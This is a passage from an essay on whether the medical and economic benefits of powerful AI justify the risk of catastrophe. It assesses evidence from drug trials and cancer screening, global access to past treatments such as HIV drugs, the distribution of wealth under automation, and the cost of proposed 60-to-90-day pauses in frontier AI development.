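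The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 adults in China to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. It mainly tested safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver damage. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. On average, this rose by 98.4 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on placebo.

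If that gap of about 119 milliliters lasted for years, it would matter a great deal to patients. But a few unusual patients can shift the average of a group of 18, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts years. The result also doesn't show that anyone lived longer. It's an encouraging intermediate result, and it's better evidence than any laboratory test because it comes from sick people.

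Insilico has now started a phase 3 trial that will compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that the first patient took a dose in September 2026 and that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. The drug could still fail at this stage. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* cites a study of 640 phase 3 trials of new treatments, which found that 54 percent failed, most often because the drug didn't work well enough.

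Rentosertib entered its first human trial in 2021, so by October 2029 it will have spent about eight years in testing, almost exactly the median for ordinary drugs. AI saved Insilico about three years at the start and, on the current schedule, almost no time after that.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to reaching patients. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of people who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Patients in those trials also had less itching and a better quality of life. The drug company Takeda then tested it against an approved pill, deucravacitinib, in 606 adults. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that after 16 weeks, skin had cleared completely in 36.5 percent of people on zasocitinib and 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027,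 according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

These results show a benefit to patients, since people with psoriasis want clear skin. It is less certain that AI deserves the credit. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug by combining physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that researchers already knew. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and its head of research would not describe it as the first AI drug to win approval. Journalists will probably still describe zasocitinib that way if the FDA approves it.

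Psoriasis suits fast trials because doctors can see the disease and a good drug clears it within months. Researchers trying to prevent Alzheimer's disease may have to wait years to learn whether a drug works. AI's first successes will therefore probably come in diseases where results appear quickly, many of which are not the ones that kill the most people.

### Screening for breast cancer

AI can also help patients without producing a new drug. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and had no more false alarms. The medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had also shown a 44 percent cut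 in the radiologists' reading workload.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more women, because screening also picks up some tumors that would never have caused harm. A better sign of benefit is a drop in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There should be fewer of these if AI catches dangerous tumors earlier. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

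The trial is large and well designed, but its result for the women is still intermediate. Researchers would have to follow them for many more years to learn whether fewer die. The lighter workload is already a benefit, particularly where radiologists are scarce.

### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues that much of the delay comes from what trials have to measure. A trial that tests whether patients stay in remission for five years has to follow them for five years, and raising the odds that the drug works doesn't shorten that time.

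In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei replies that AI should also make the effects of drugs larger, and that drugs with larger effects need smaller and cheaper trials. He is right about this, and the difference can be dramatic. A trial that measures survival ends once enough patients have died to tell the two groups apart. The standard formula for the number of deaths is

D = 42 / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the old one, and the 42 comes from the usual requirement of a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A trial needs about 510 deaths if the new drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, and about 87 if it halves the rate. If a trial has 1,000 patients, half of them on the old drug, and the disease kills 5 percent of that half each year, the trial would take about 16 years to show that the weaker drug works and about two and a half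 to show that the stronger one does.

So Teslo and Amodei can both be right. A drug can take far less time to test if it has a much larger effect, but not if it is merely more likely to work. The phase 1 results are evidence only that AI's drugs are more likely to be tolerable. The claim that AI will produce drugs with much larger effects is still a forecast.

A large effect doesn't shorten the search for rare side effects, however. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people. For example, the two trials of zasocitinib enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients, although a few dozen would have been enough to show that a drug clears skin in 70 percent of people when a placebo does so in 12 percent.

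Finding those people is slow too. A quarter of cancer trials fail to enroll enough patients for a statistically reliable answer, and 18 percent close with less than half their enrollment target, according to research cited in *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma, dosed its first phase 3 patient in January 2026. It needs 786 people for each of two trials and doesn't expect to finish enrolling them until the first half of 2028. AI can help by matching patients to trials, but if it also multiplies the number of drug candidates, more trials will compete for the same patients.

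Amodei's proposed reforms would replace some of this testing with computation:

- AI would predict whether a drug is toxic, so companies could avoid testing it on several animal species.
- Models of how the body handles a drug would narrow down the doses to try.
- "Synthetic control arms" would replace some of the patients in the comparison group with data or simulation, so that a trial needs fewer recruits.
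- Surrogate endpoints would let a trial stop at an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for patients to recover or die.

He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept each method, so that companies can use it as soon as it works. This is sensible even if his forecasts prove wrong, because regulators would not accept a method that failed the standard. He also wants more radical forms of accelerated approval for treatments that work "really well out of the blue". The case for those depends much more on his forecasts. Teslo would prefer more and faster early trials in people. Her proposal fits the success rates better, because most theories about disease fail in phase 2, where AI has yet to show a clear advantage.

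Surrogate endpoints, such as tumor growth, would probably save the most time, but they also carry the most risk. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*, describes an example unrelated to AI. In a global trial, ivonescimab with chemotherapy held back lung cancer for longer than the standard drug, Keytruda, with chemotherapy. It is still unclear whether the patients will also live longer. A regulator who relies on tumor growth can approve such a drug years earlier, but will sometimes approve one that doesn't extend life.

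AI might help find surrogates that predict survival better. Transformer points out that this is circular, because AI would have to learn them from human trials, which still run at today's speed. Each completed trial adds data that could shorten later ones, so the circularity isn't a permanent barrier. But the first few rounds of trials would be slow and would take up much of the five to ten years that Amodei allows for a century of progress.

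### Will AI cure cancer?

Weak financial incentives hold medicine back, as well as biology and regulation. Emilia Javorsky, a physician scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that Silicon Valley has repeatedly misunderstood what limits medical progress. New antibiotics, for example, make little money because doctors have to use them sparingly to prevent resistance. Companies also abandon drugs for financial reasons, as happened with tanespimycin, which was hard to produce and had little time left on its patent. If AI made trials much cheaper, some of these drugs would become worth developing, but an antibiotic that doctors keep in reserve would still sell poorly.

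Marcus, in *F Cancer*, relays these examples and mostly agrees with Javorsky, though he thinks she underrates how much better the algorithms need to become. The summary of her essay *AI vs Cancer* says that AI does speed up some cancer research and calls the reality "more complicated — and more hopeful" than the promises.

People who run biotechnology companies tend to hold a similar view. Eric Kelsic, who heads Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people do. Jacob Kimmel, whose company NewLimit works on longevity, thinks progress will depend on how fast scientists can gather useful observations as well as on how clever they or their machines are. He adds that industrial robots still struggle with laboratory work, which involves many small decisions based on faint signals. Both men pitch AI-assisted biology to investors and would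 gain from bigger claims, which makes their restraint somewhat more credible.

The journalist Kelsey Piper asks for "receipts", meaning evidence that AI is already speeding up science. In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) recalls that one of the first widely shared pieces of evidence was a fraud, an MIT doctoral student's claim that scientists with an AI tool had discovered 44 percent more new materials. The mathematical proofs AI has produced since that article appeared in March 2026 are evidence of a kind, but unlike a cancer drug, a proof can be checked by computer, and within a day.

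Some potential patients would accept slower AI development. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She writes that she will "wait a little longer for a cure" if this lets the world approach AI more carefully. Someone who already has an aggressive tumor might well choose differently.

### What benefit discount fits the evidence

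Any benefit discount for medicine is partly guesswork, and it needs a deadline. The ranges below are judgments about what will happen within ten years after powerful AI arrives, the period in Amodei's forecast. They assume that AI becomes as capable as he expects, and they cover only whether the treatments will exist and work, not who can get them.

A discount of about 0.7 to 0.9 seems reasonable for clearly better treatments of several common diseases. AI already speeds up the design of molecules, some candidates are in late trials, and one that machine learning helped to find is under review. The promise can also be met even if most candidates fail. If developers start with a hundred and nine in ten fail, patients still get ten new drugs. The figure is below 1 mainly because testing takes eight years, so a drug that enters trials three years after powerful AI arrives could easily miss the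 deadline.

The evidence supports a probability of roughly 0.05 to 0.3 that most cancers will be cured within ten years. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and the promise covers most of them. Cancer drugs are also among the least likely to succeed, with a success rate of 3.4 percent in one estimate, compared with 20.9 percent for other drugs. Their trials take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Doctors also need years of follow-up to know that a cure has lasted. The top of the range allows for drugs with such large effects that trials become short, as Amodei expects. The range would be a good deal higher with a deadline of 30 years.

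A discount of 0.01 to 0.1 is about the most anyone can justify for halting aging, and even that range is mostly a guess. None of the trials above tested whether a treatment slows human aging, let alone stops it. AI would have to find the first treatment that does with very little data, because humans and even monkeys take decades to age.

Testing would be a smaller obstacle than it seems. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. If a company gave 5,000 people aged 60 a drug that completely stopped this rise, and gave another 5,000 a placebo, the difference in deaths would become clear after about six years. If the drug instead lowered their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, as in Bostrom's model, the trial would need only a few months. The low discount therefore comes from doubt that anyone will find such a drug in time. Someone who thinks superintelligence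 could work out human biology with few new experiments should choose a higher figure, but would be relying on an argument about intelligence that no medical results support.

The three benefits also differ greatly in size. Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, about 16 percent of all deaths. In Bostrom's model, where people have 40 years left, removing those deaths would add about seven and a half years. This overstates the gain, because many of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. If the cures were certain, they would justify a 16 percent risk of catastrophe. Multiplying the gain by a discount between 0.05 and 0.3 lowers that threshold to between 1 and 5 percent. For the end of aging, which Bostrom's model assumes would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, a discount of 0.01 to 0.1 gives thresholds from 25 to 77 percent. Only the end of aging could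 justify a very high risk in this model, and it has the least evidence of the three.

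## Would the benefits reach most people, and what if they do not?

The discounts for medicine in the last section left out access, which matters because a cure helps only the patients who get it. The obvious way to include access is to multiply by the share of people the treatment would reach. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending aging, and the treatment would reach half the world, the combined benefit discount is 0.05. That is the correct average, but a guaranteed benefit for one person in ten is a different gamble from a one-in-ten chance of a benefit for everyone, even though the expected value is the same.

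### One chance in ten, or one person in ten

In Bostrom's now-or-never model, a one-in-ten chance of the 1,400-year life for everyone gave a risk threshold of 77 percent. If the treatment were certain to work but only the richest tenth of the world could pay for it, the average gain would be the same, and so would the threshold based on it. Individually, though, a rich person should accept a risk of up to 97 percent, and everyone else should accept none, because they would share the danger without benefiting.

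At a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, launching would raise the remaining life expectancy of the richest tenth of people from 40 years to 700 and cut everyone else's from 40 to 20. The average would still more than double, to 88 years. If people voted purely on their own life expectancy, the launch would lose by nine to one at any level of risk.

The difference disappears if nobody knows in advance who will get the treatment. If people expected a fair lottery for it after the launch, each would have a one-in-ten chance of getting it, so each should accept a 77 percent risk. In practice, most people could make a good guess about whether they would get it, based on their country and their savings.

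If extra years lose value as a life gets longer, as Bostrom allows, the threshold falls from 77 percent to 56 percent in both cases, because the adjustment concerns how much a long life is worth to the person living it. The two cases differ if we give priority to the worse off, so that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. One simple version of this rule is based on each person's prospects before the launch, and counts every doubling of life expectancy as equally good, whoever gets it, and every halving as equally bad. The table applies this version to Bostrom's model.

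| Share of people who get 1,400 years | Threshold if everyone has an equal chance | Threshold if people know who will get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 77% | 30% |
| 50% | 94% | 83% |
| 100% | 97% | 97% |

In the second row, at a risk of 30 percent, one person's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 980 while nine people's falls from 40 to 28, and the rule treats the one gain as offsetting the nine losses. Someone who cared only about the worst-off group would refuse any risk until everybody had access. If the gain is only 20 years, it hardly matters whether everyone has an equal chance of getting it or the recipients are already known. When one person in ten gets it, the threshold is about 5 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second.

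People who miss out at first may still get the treatment later. The model multiplies their gain by the chance that they survive the wait. At the ordinary death rate of 1 in 40 a year, that chance is 78 percent for a ten-year wait and 61 percent for a twenty-year wait. Someone who has to wait 20 years for the 1,400-year life should still accept a risk of up to 95 percent. Late access is therefore far better than none if the treatment ends aging. Waiting is much worse for people who are already ill. If a disease kills a fifth of its untreated patients each year, only 21 percent survive a seven-year wait for the cure.

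### Does priority to the worse off favor speed?

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favors launching sooner. Old and sick people can't wait long for a safer launch, and poor and miserable people have less to lose and more to gain from a much better life. Policy analysts often give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and doing so here makes the best launch date earlier than in his neutral calculation.

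He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so people there might have more years left and prefer to wait. He answers that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Having a younger population narrows the gap in remaining years but doesn't close it.

He also asks whether old people are better off because they have already had more life, which would give their interests less weight and favor a later launch. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim to it. Many people would probably disagree, but the example shows that how long someone has already lived isn't all that matters.

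The more doubtful premise is that the worse off would receive the benefits. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. His argument depends on the answers. A sick woman with a life expectancy of 8 years should accept a risk of up to 71 percent for an immediate gain of 20 years, compared with 33 percent for the average person. If the treatment reaches her ten years late, the most she should accept falls to 42 percent, and if it arrives 20 years late, to 17 percent. If she has to wait more than about 13 years, she should be more cautious than an average person who gets the treatment at once.

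If the treatment would give her 1,400 years, however, her threshold would still be 93 percent after a 20-year wait. So the argument from priority still holds despite long delays in access if AI ends aging, but not if AI brings ordinary medical progress. If the worse off never get the treatment, a launch brings them a risk of death and no benefit, so giving them priority becomes a reason for caution.

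### How quickly past treatments spread

HIV drugs are the best-documented case of a lifesaving treatment that reached rich countries first. Three-drug combinations, which turned a fatal infection into a manageable one, became available there in late 1996 and cost about $10,000 a year. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) reports that United Nations agencies, academics and major donors argued against paying for the drugs in poor countries and favored spending on prevention.

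In September 2003, only about 1 percent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed AIDS drugs were getting them (50,000 of 4.1 million). Treatment by then cost a dollar a day or less, according to *WHO declares failure to deliver AIDS medicines a global health emergency* (2003), in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization. In South Africa, coverage rose from 3 percent in 2003 to 23 percent in 2005, according to figures published by the Harvard School of Public Health (2008) with a study of the lives lost to delay. UNAIDS, the United Nations program on HIV and AIDS, estimated that 56 percent of eligible people in sub-Saharan Africa had treatment by the end of 2011.

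The gap eventually closed. UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026) estimates that 85 percent of people living with HIV in eastern and southern Africa were on treatment in 2025, compared with 80 percent in North America and western and central Europe. These estimates would have seemed absurd in 2003, though both have wide margins of error. Coverage was lower in western and central Africa, at 74 percent, and only 55 percent of infected children worldwide were on treatment.

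AIDS deaths peaked in 2004, at 2.1 million, eight years after the treatment was introduced. They fell to 1.3 million by 2010 and to 570,000 by 2025. Not all the early deaths were preventable, since many people didn't know they were infected and some would have started treatment too late. Still, most of the people who needed the drugs in those first years never got them, even though access later improved.

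Ford and colleagues explain what changed. In early 2001, an Indian company announced that it could make the three-drug treatment for less than a dollar a day. Competition between generic manufacturers then cut the price to almost $50 a year within a decade. Patients' groups campaigned for access, and South Africa's government fought 39 drug companies in court over its right to import cheaper medicines. Large donor programs began paying for treatment from 2003. Malawi and other badly affected countries had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, so nurses took over most of the care, and later trials confirmed that they did it well. The number of people treated worldwide grew from about 300,000 in 2002 to 3 million in 2007, according to *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices*.

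The rollout of hepatitis C treatment has gone worse than that of HIV treatment, even though hepatitis C can be cured and HIV drugs must be taken for life. The modern cures went on sale in 2013. WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* (2026) finds that only 20 percent of eligible people have received treatment since 2015. In 2024 the disease killed about 240,000 people, only 12 percent fewer than in 2015, and 11 million people who knew they had it were still not on treatment.

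COVID-19 vaccines also went first to rich countries, which had bought most of the early supply. By the end of 2021, a year after the first approvals, most people in those countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

HIV treatment took about 15 years to reach half of eligible people in sub-Saharan Africa, and hepatitis C treatment has reached far fewer than half worldwide after more than a decade. Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, which would require medicines to spread much faster than these did. AI might help by making drugs cheaper to produce or clinics easier to run, but that adds a second forecast to the one about cures.

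Exclusion happens inside rich countries too. *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine* (Thomas, 2024) describes a neurologist with a seven-centimeter brain tumor whose colleagues blamed her symptoms on stress and wouldn't order a scan, so software that reads scans perfectly would not have helped her. Her case was not unusual. In a study Thomas cites, almost one in three British patients with brain tumors had to see doctors at least five times before getting the right diagnosis.

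On this record, it seems reasonable to expect 20 to 50 percent of the people who need a new cure to get it within ten years of its approval. This estimate is a judgment, and it would be too low for a cheap pill that needs no diagnosis. Counting only the people who would get the cure within ten years lowers the last section's threshold for curing most cancers from 1–5 percent to about 0.2–3 percent.

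### Who would own the wealth?

Most people get their income by working, so they might miss out on AI's wealth if AI takes over the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write that owners of capital have historically received only 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries. They think nearly all income could eventually go to owners.

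They argue that workers have shared in past growth because machines could not run without people. A delivery company with more trucks than drivers gains little from another truck but will pay well for another driver. So when rich people saved and bought more equipment, the return on equipment fell and wages rose. If trucks can drive themselves, and robots can build and repair them, owners can keep adding machines without bidding up anyone's wages.

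How widely the benefits spread would depend on who owns the machines. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel calculate that income inequality would rise to about 0.75 if all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mix of assets. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

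They expect a result worse than 0.75 because people don't all hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which automation wouldn't make more productive. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks at all. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies aren't on the stock market, so only large investors can buy into them.

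All of this assumes that machines can replace people almost completely. Trammell and Patel say that if AI still needs human labor for some important work, labor's share of income could increase. The weak links that might limit growth would then also protect wages. The largest growth forecasts are therefore less attractive to an ordinary worker than they look, because the conditions that would allow explosive growth would also end most people's claim on it.

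Albrecht (2026), replying in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticizes the essay for combining several separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers and who really pays a tax on capital. Separating them is useful because someone can accept that labor's share of income will fall without accepting that it will reach zero.

For about 75 years, poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average because they could import modern equipment and employ underused workers to run it. Full automation would also end that advantage. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could even make some of these countries poorer. If factories abroad need less labor and fewer raw materials, countries that depend on selling either will earn less from their exports.

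The possibility that AI lowers some people's incomes matters for the risk threshold. Those people would be worse off even if AI carried no risk of catastrophe, unless cheaper goods, better medicine or compensation made up the loss.

### A small share of a much larger economy

A worker's income can rise even if their share of total income falls. If the economy grows tenfold and the worker's share falls by 80 percent, their income doubles. Prices can also fall, as they did for HIV drugs, and people can benefit from a company's ideas without owning any part of it.

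Redistribution would also take a smaller share of output in a richer world. The version of Jones's growth model in which extra consumption loses value quickly (a parameter of 2) can be used to estimate how much smaller. Suppose AI immediately and permanently makes an economy ten times as rich, and everyone starts with average American consumption. The table's first two columns show how the economy divides its output, and the thresholds come from extending Jones's formula.

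| Who gets the gains | Consumption of the other nine people in ten | Risk threshold for average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10 times today's | 13% |
| One person in ten gets everything | unchanged | 1.6% |
| One person in ten, who pays to double everyone else's consumption | 2 times today's | 8.4% |

If one person in ten gets all the growth, the growth loses almost nine-tenths of its value, because consuming 91 times as much as today isn't much better for that person than consuming ten times as much. But doubling what the other nine consume takes only 9 percent of the new output and restores more than half of the value. So in this model, the case for AI depends much more on whether most people get a modest share than on whether growth is enormous.

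Whether anyone would pay the 9 percent is a political question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) observe that people who didn't yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would have insured themselves against AI. The winners would then be contractually obliged to compensate the losers. Real workers could never buy this insurance, but taxing the winners to compensate them has roughly the same effect. If those taxes reduce output too much, though, it may be impossible to leave everyone better off, and workers who lose out would be rational to oppose the technology.

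Trammell and Patel think some of the usual drawbacks of redistribution would shrink. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly so that they will work hard, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters may also be more willing to tax inherited fortunes than wages. But capital can move abroad more easily than workers can, and faster growth lets it shift sooner. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return.

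Korinek and Stiglitz hope to limit inequality by taxing things that nobody can move or produce more of, such as land. If machines became easy to copy, most of the gains would eventually go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, and taxing them wouldn't discourage production. Trammell and Patel agree that such taxes are efficient but point out that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income today and that this share may stay low for a long time. Until it grows, the tax could not raise enough money to limit inequality.

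The benefits are even less likely to be shared across borders. Korinek and Stiglitz note that no global system exists for making the winners in one country compensate the losers in another. HIV funding shows that even small sums can be hard to raise. In 2025, poor and middle-income countries had $17.6 billion for HIV, which is $4.3 billion less than UNAIDS thinks they will need each year by 2030. The shortfall is very small relative to the world economy, yet international funding fell by 18 percent that year, the largest drop in almost two decades. Countries' own spending, which provides about 60 percent of the money, rose by 4 percent.

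### Would faster AI narrow the gap?

Suppose AI finds a cure in 2040, rich countries use it at once, and poor countries get it in 2055. If the 15-year gap comes from a patent that has to expire, finding the cure in 2035 would bring it to poor countries in 2050, so both groups would get it five years sooner. But if poor countries can't use the cure until they have clinics, trained staff and reliable funding, and these won't be ready until 2055, finding it in 2035 would help only rich countries. People in poor countries would face the danger from AI five years sooner without getting the cure any earlier.

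Hepatitis B is close to this second case. A highly effective vaccine has existed for decades, and babies need the first dose soon after birth. In 2024, only 17 percent of newborns in WHO's African region got that dose, and 20 of the region's 47 countries had not introduced it by 2025. Hepatitis B kills about 1.1 million people a year, 17 percent more than in 2015. A better vaccine would do little for babies born far from a clinic that stocks it.

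Generic manufacturers, campaigners and donors could not start spreading HIV treatment until the drugs existed, so an earlier discovery would probably have let them start earlier. But they might still have faced the same resistance from donors and the same shortage of staff. If a fund and a network of nurses had been ready in 1996, they could have saved many of the people who died waiting for treatment.

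AI could narrow some gaps directly. If it can guide a nurse through a diagnosis that now requires a specialist, it would supply what Malawi lacked most, and getting it sooner would help the worse off most. This is the strongest reason to think the next medical technology might spread faster than HIV drugs did. The benefit would still depend on someone providing the nurse, the tests and the medicine.

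The gap in wealth looks harder to close after full automation. Workers have had political power partly because the economy needed them, and they may lose some of that power when it no longer does. Trammell and Patel think democracies could still share power and wealth under full automation, but warn against assuming they will by default. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that workers should believe innovators who promise to support them after getting rich enough, since the innovators could always say they aren't rich enough yet. A tax agreement or a public stake in AI companies would be easier to obtain while workers can still bargain for it. More time before full automation would help, provided governments used it.

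## How much of the benefit would a slower path lose?

Suppose that without AI, doctors would learn to cure cancer in 2200. A commenter on an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence imagined that AI able to replace human researchers arrives in 2035 and brings the cure forward to 2040. The earlier cure would save 160 years' worth of patients. If the AI came a year later and the cure slipped to 2041, it would still save 159 years' worth. People who argue for speed often cite the whole benefit, but a slower path loses only the benefit that would have come during the delay.

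How much is lost to a delay depends on what else has to happen before patients benefit. The loss can be close to zero, but it can also be enormous, since nearly 10 million people die of cancer each year.

### What a year of progress is worth

The economist Matt Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), supposes that American technology advances 5 percent faster than usual for one year. Output per person, now about $90,000, would grow by 2.1 percent that year instead of 2 percent, before returning to 2 percent growth. Each American would be about $90 better off that year and in later years, because growth would continue from a slightly higher level. Clancy compares this to a runner who sprints briefly, then returns to her old pace but stays ahead of where she would have been.

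Clancy also counts a gain in health. American life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years per year. If medical progress explains most of that rise, 5 percent more progress adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to the average life. US government estimates of the value of a year of life range from $282,000 to $1.5 million, and he uses the lowest.

| Gain from one slightly faster year | Per American | For 340 million Americans |
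|---|---|---|
| $90 a year for 25 years | $2,250 | $765 billion |
| 1.8 days of life | $1,410 | $479 billion |
| Total | $3,660 | about $1.2 trillion |

He stops at 25 years because the average American is about 40 and might retire at 65. He gives future dollars the same weight as present ones, leaves out people not yet born, and assumes that everyone shares in the gains. He also built a fuller model that includes population change, future generations and discounting, and it also gives $1.2 trillion at its default settings.

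Clancy wasn't writing about AI, but his estimate can be scaled up. Stopping all American progress for a year would lose 20 times as much, or about $25 trillion. Delaying AI would lose far less, because most other progress would continue. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth and improves health in proportion, losing one year of that boost would cost about $6 trillion.

These sums look less decisive if we value the years of life at risk at the same rate. At $282,000 a year, the 40 years that an average American has left are worth about $11.3 million, so the $3,660 gain is worth a 1 in 3,100 chance of losing them. Americans should therefore give up the $1.2 trillion if doing so lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.03 percentage points. The threshold is 0.16 points for the $6 trillion and 0.65 points for the full year of progress.

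In Clancy's analogy, the runner never loses her lead, so applying his method to a delay means assuming that the country never catches up. But chips and ideas might keep accumulating during a pause, letting AI developers catch up afterwards. If Americans were behind for five years instead of 25, they would lose only a fifth as much income. A sudden catch-up, though, is one of the things Bostrom feared from a badly designed pause.

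### Arriving sooner

The philosopher Toby Ord asks what faster progress is worth over the whole future, not just to people alive now. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws the value of human life at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the value of our future. Advancing all progress by a year moves the curve one year to the left. Ord's later paper, *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), shows that this could be good or bad depending on how humanity's future ends.

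Take a very short future in which five successive years are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then humanity dies out.

| | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Progress a year ahead, end also a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

If an asteroid ends everything on a fixed date, people whose progress is a year ahead enjoy a better final year. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps because someone eventually invents a weapon that nobody can survive, they reach the end a year sooner. In the version of the paper published by Forethought, a research organization, Ord points out that they then lose a year at the current quality of life and get nothing in its place.

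We know very little about which of these cases we are in, so Ord thinks the usual argument for faster progress is much weaker than it looks. He suggests either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, calls his argument unintuitive but powerful. It also explains that economists seldom run into the problem because they usually discount the future, which gives the distant ending almost no weight.

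A catastrophe caused by AI belongs in the last row of the table, because it can't happen before the AI exists. If developers stopped for a year and nobody used the time, the cures and the catastrophe would both be just as likely as before, but would come a year later. The year would help only if people used it to make AI safer, or if they valued another year of ordinary life.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point in *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013). He argues that speeding up progress changes how soon we arrive but not where we are going, so it doesn't make the world much better unless we are in a rush. People with fatal diseases are in a rush, so his argument is weak on the person-affecting view, where the harm of delay is that people die before the cure.

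The case for a slower path is much stronger on the impersonal view, especially if life eventually stops getting better. Suppose successive years are worth 1, 2, 3 and then 4 forever after. Being a year ahead makes them worth 2, 3 and then 4 forever after, a total gain of 3 whether humanity lasts another ten years or another million. Extinction loses 4 for every year that would have followed. If a million years would have followed, the head start justifies only an extinction risk below one in a million.

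### The price of a 60-to-90-day wait

Most proposals for pacing are for much shorter delays than the ones philosophers discuss. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower improvement in AI models and added that "progress will still seem fast". Amodei was aware of the harm delay can do, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at "perhaps 60 to 90 days", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company's safety and security researchers can use the new model during those 14 days. Anthropic also delayed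 the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

About 170,000 people die each day, so between 10 and 15 million die in 60 to 90 days. Most of them would die with or without the wait, because no model that has just finished training could produce a cure, test it and deliver it in time. The wait causes deaths later, by delaying cures. If it moves a cure from June 1 to August 30, 2038, the people whom the cure would have saved between those dates will die.

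The wait might delay the benefits by more or less than its own length. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because companies would have to wait again after each new AI model. They are still small because researchers would keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

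The table shows how many deaths each delay would cause if it postponed all the benefits. It uses the benefit discounts suggested earlier for medicine.

| Delay to the benefits | AI prevents every death | AI ends aging (discount 0.01 to 0.1) | AI cures most cancers (discount 0.05 to 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 6.3 million | 60,000 to 630,000 | 50,000 to 300,000 |
| 60 days | 10.2 million | 100,000 to 1.0 million | 80,000 to 480,000 |
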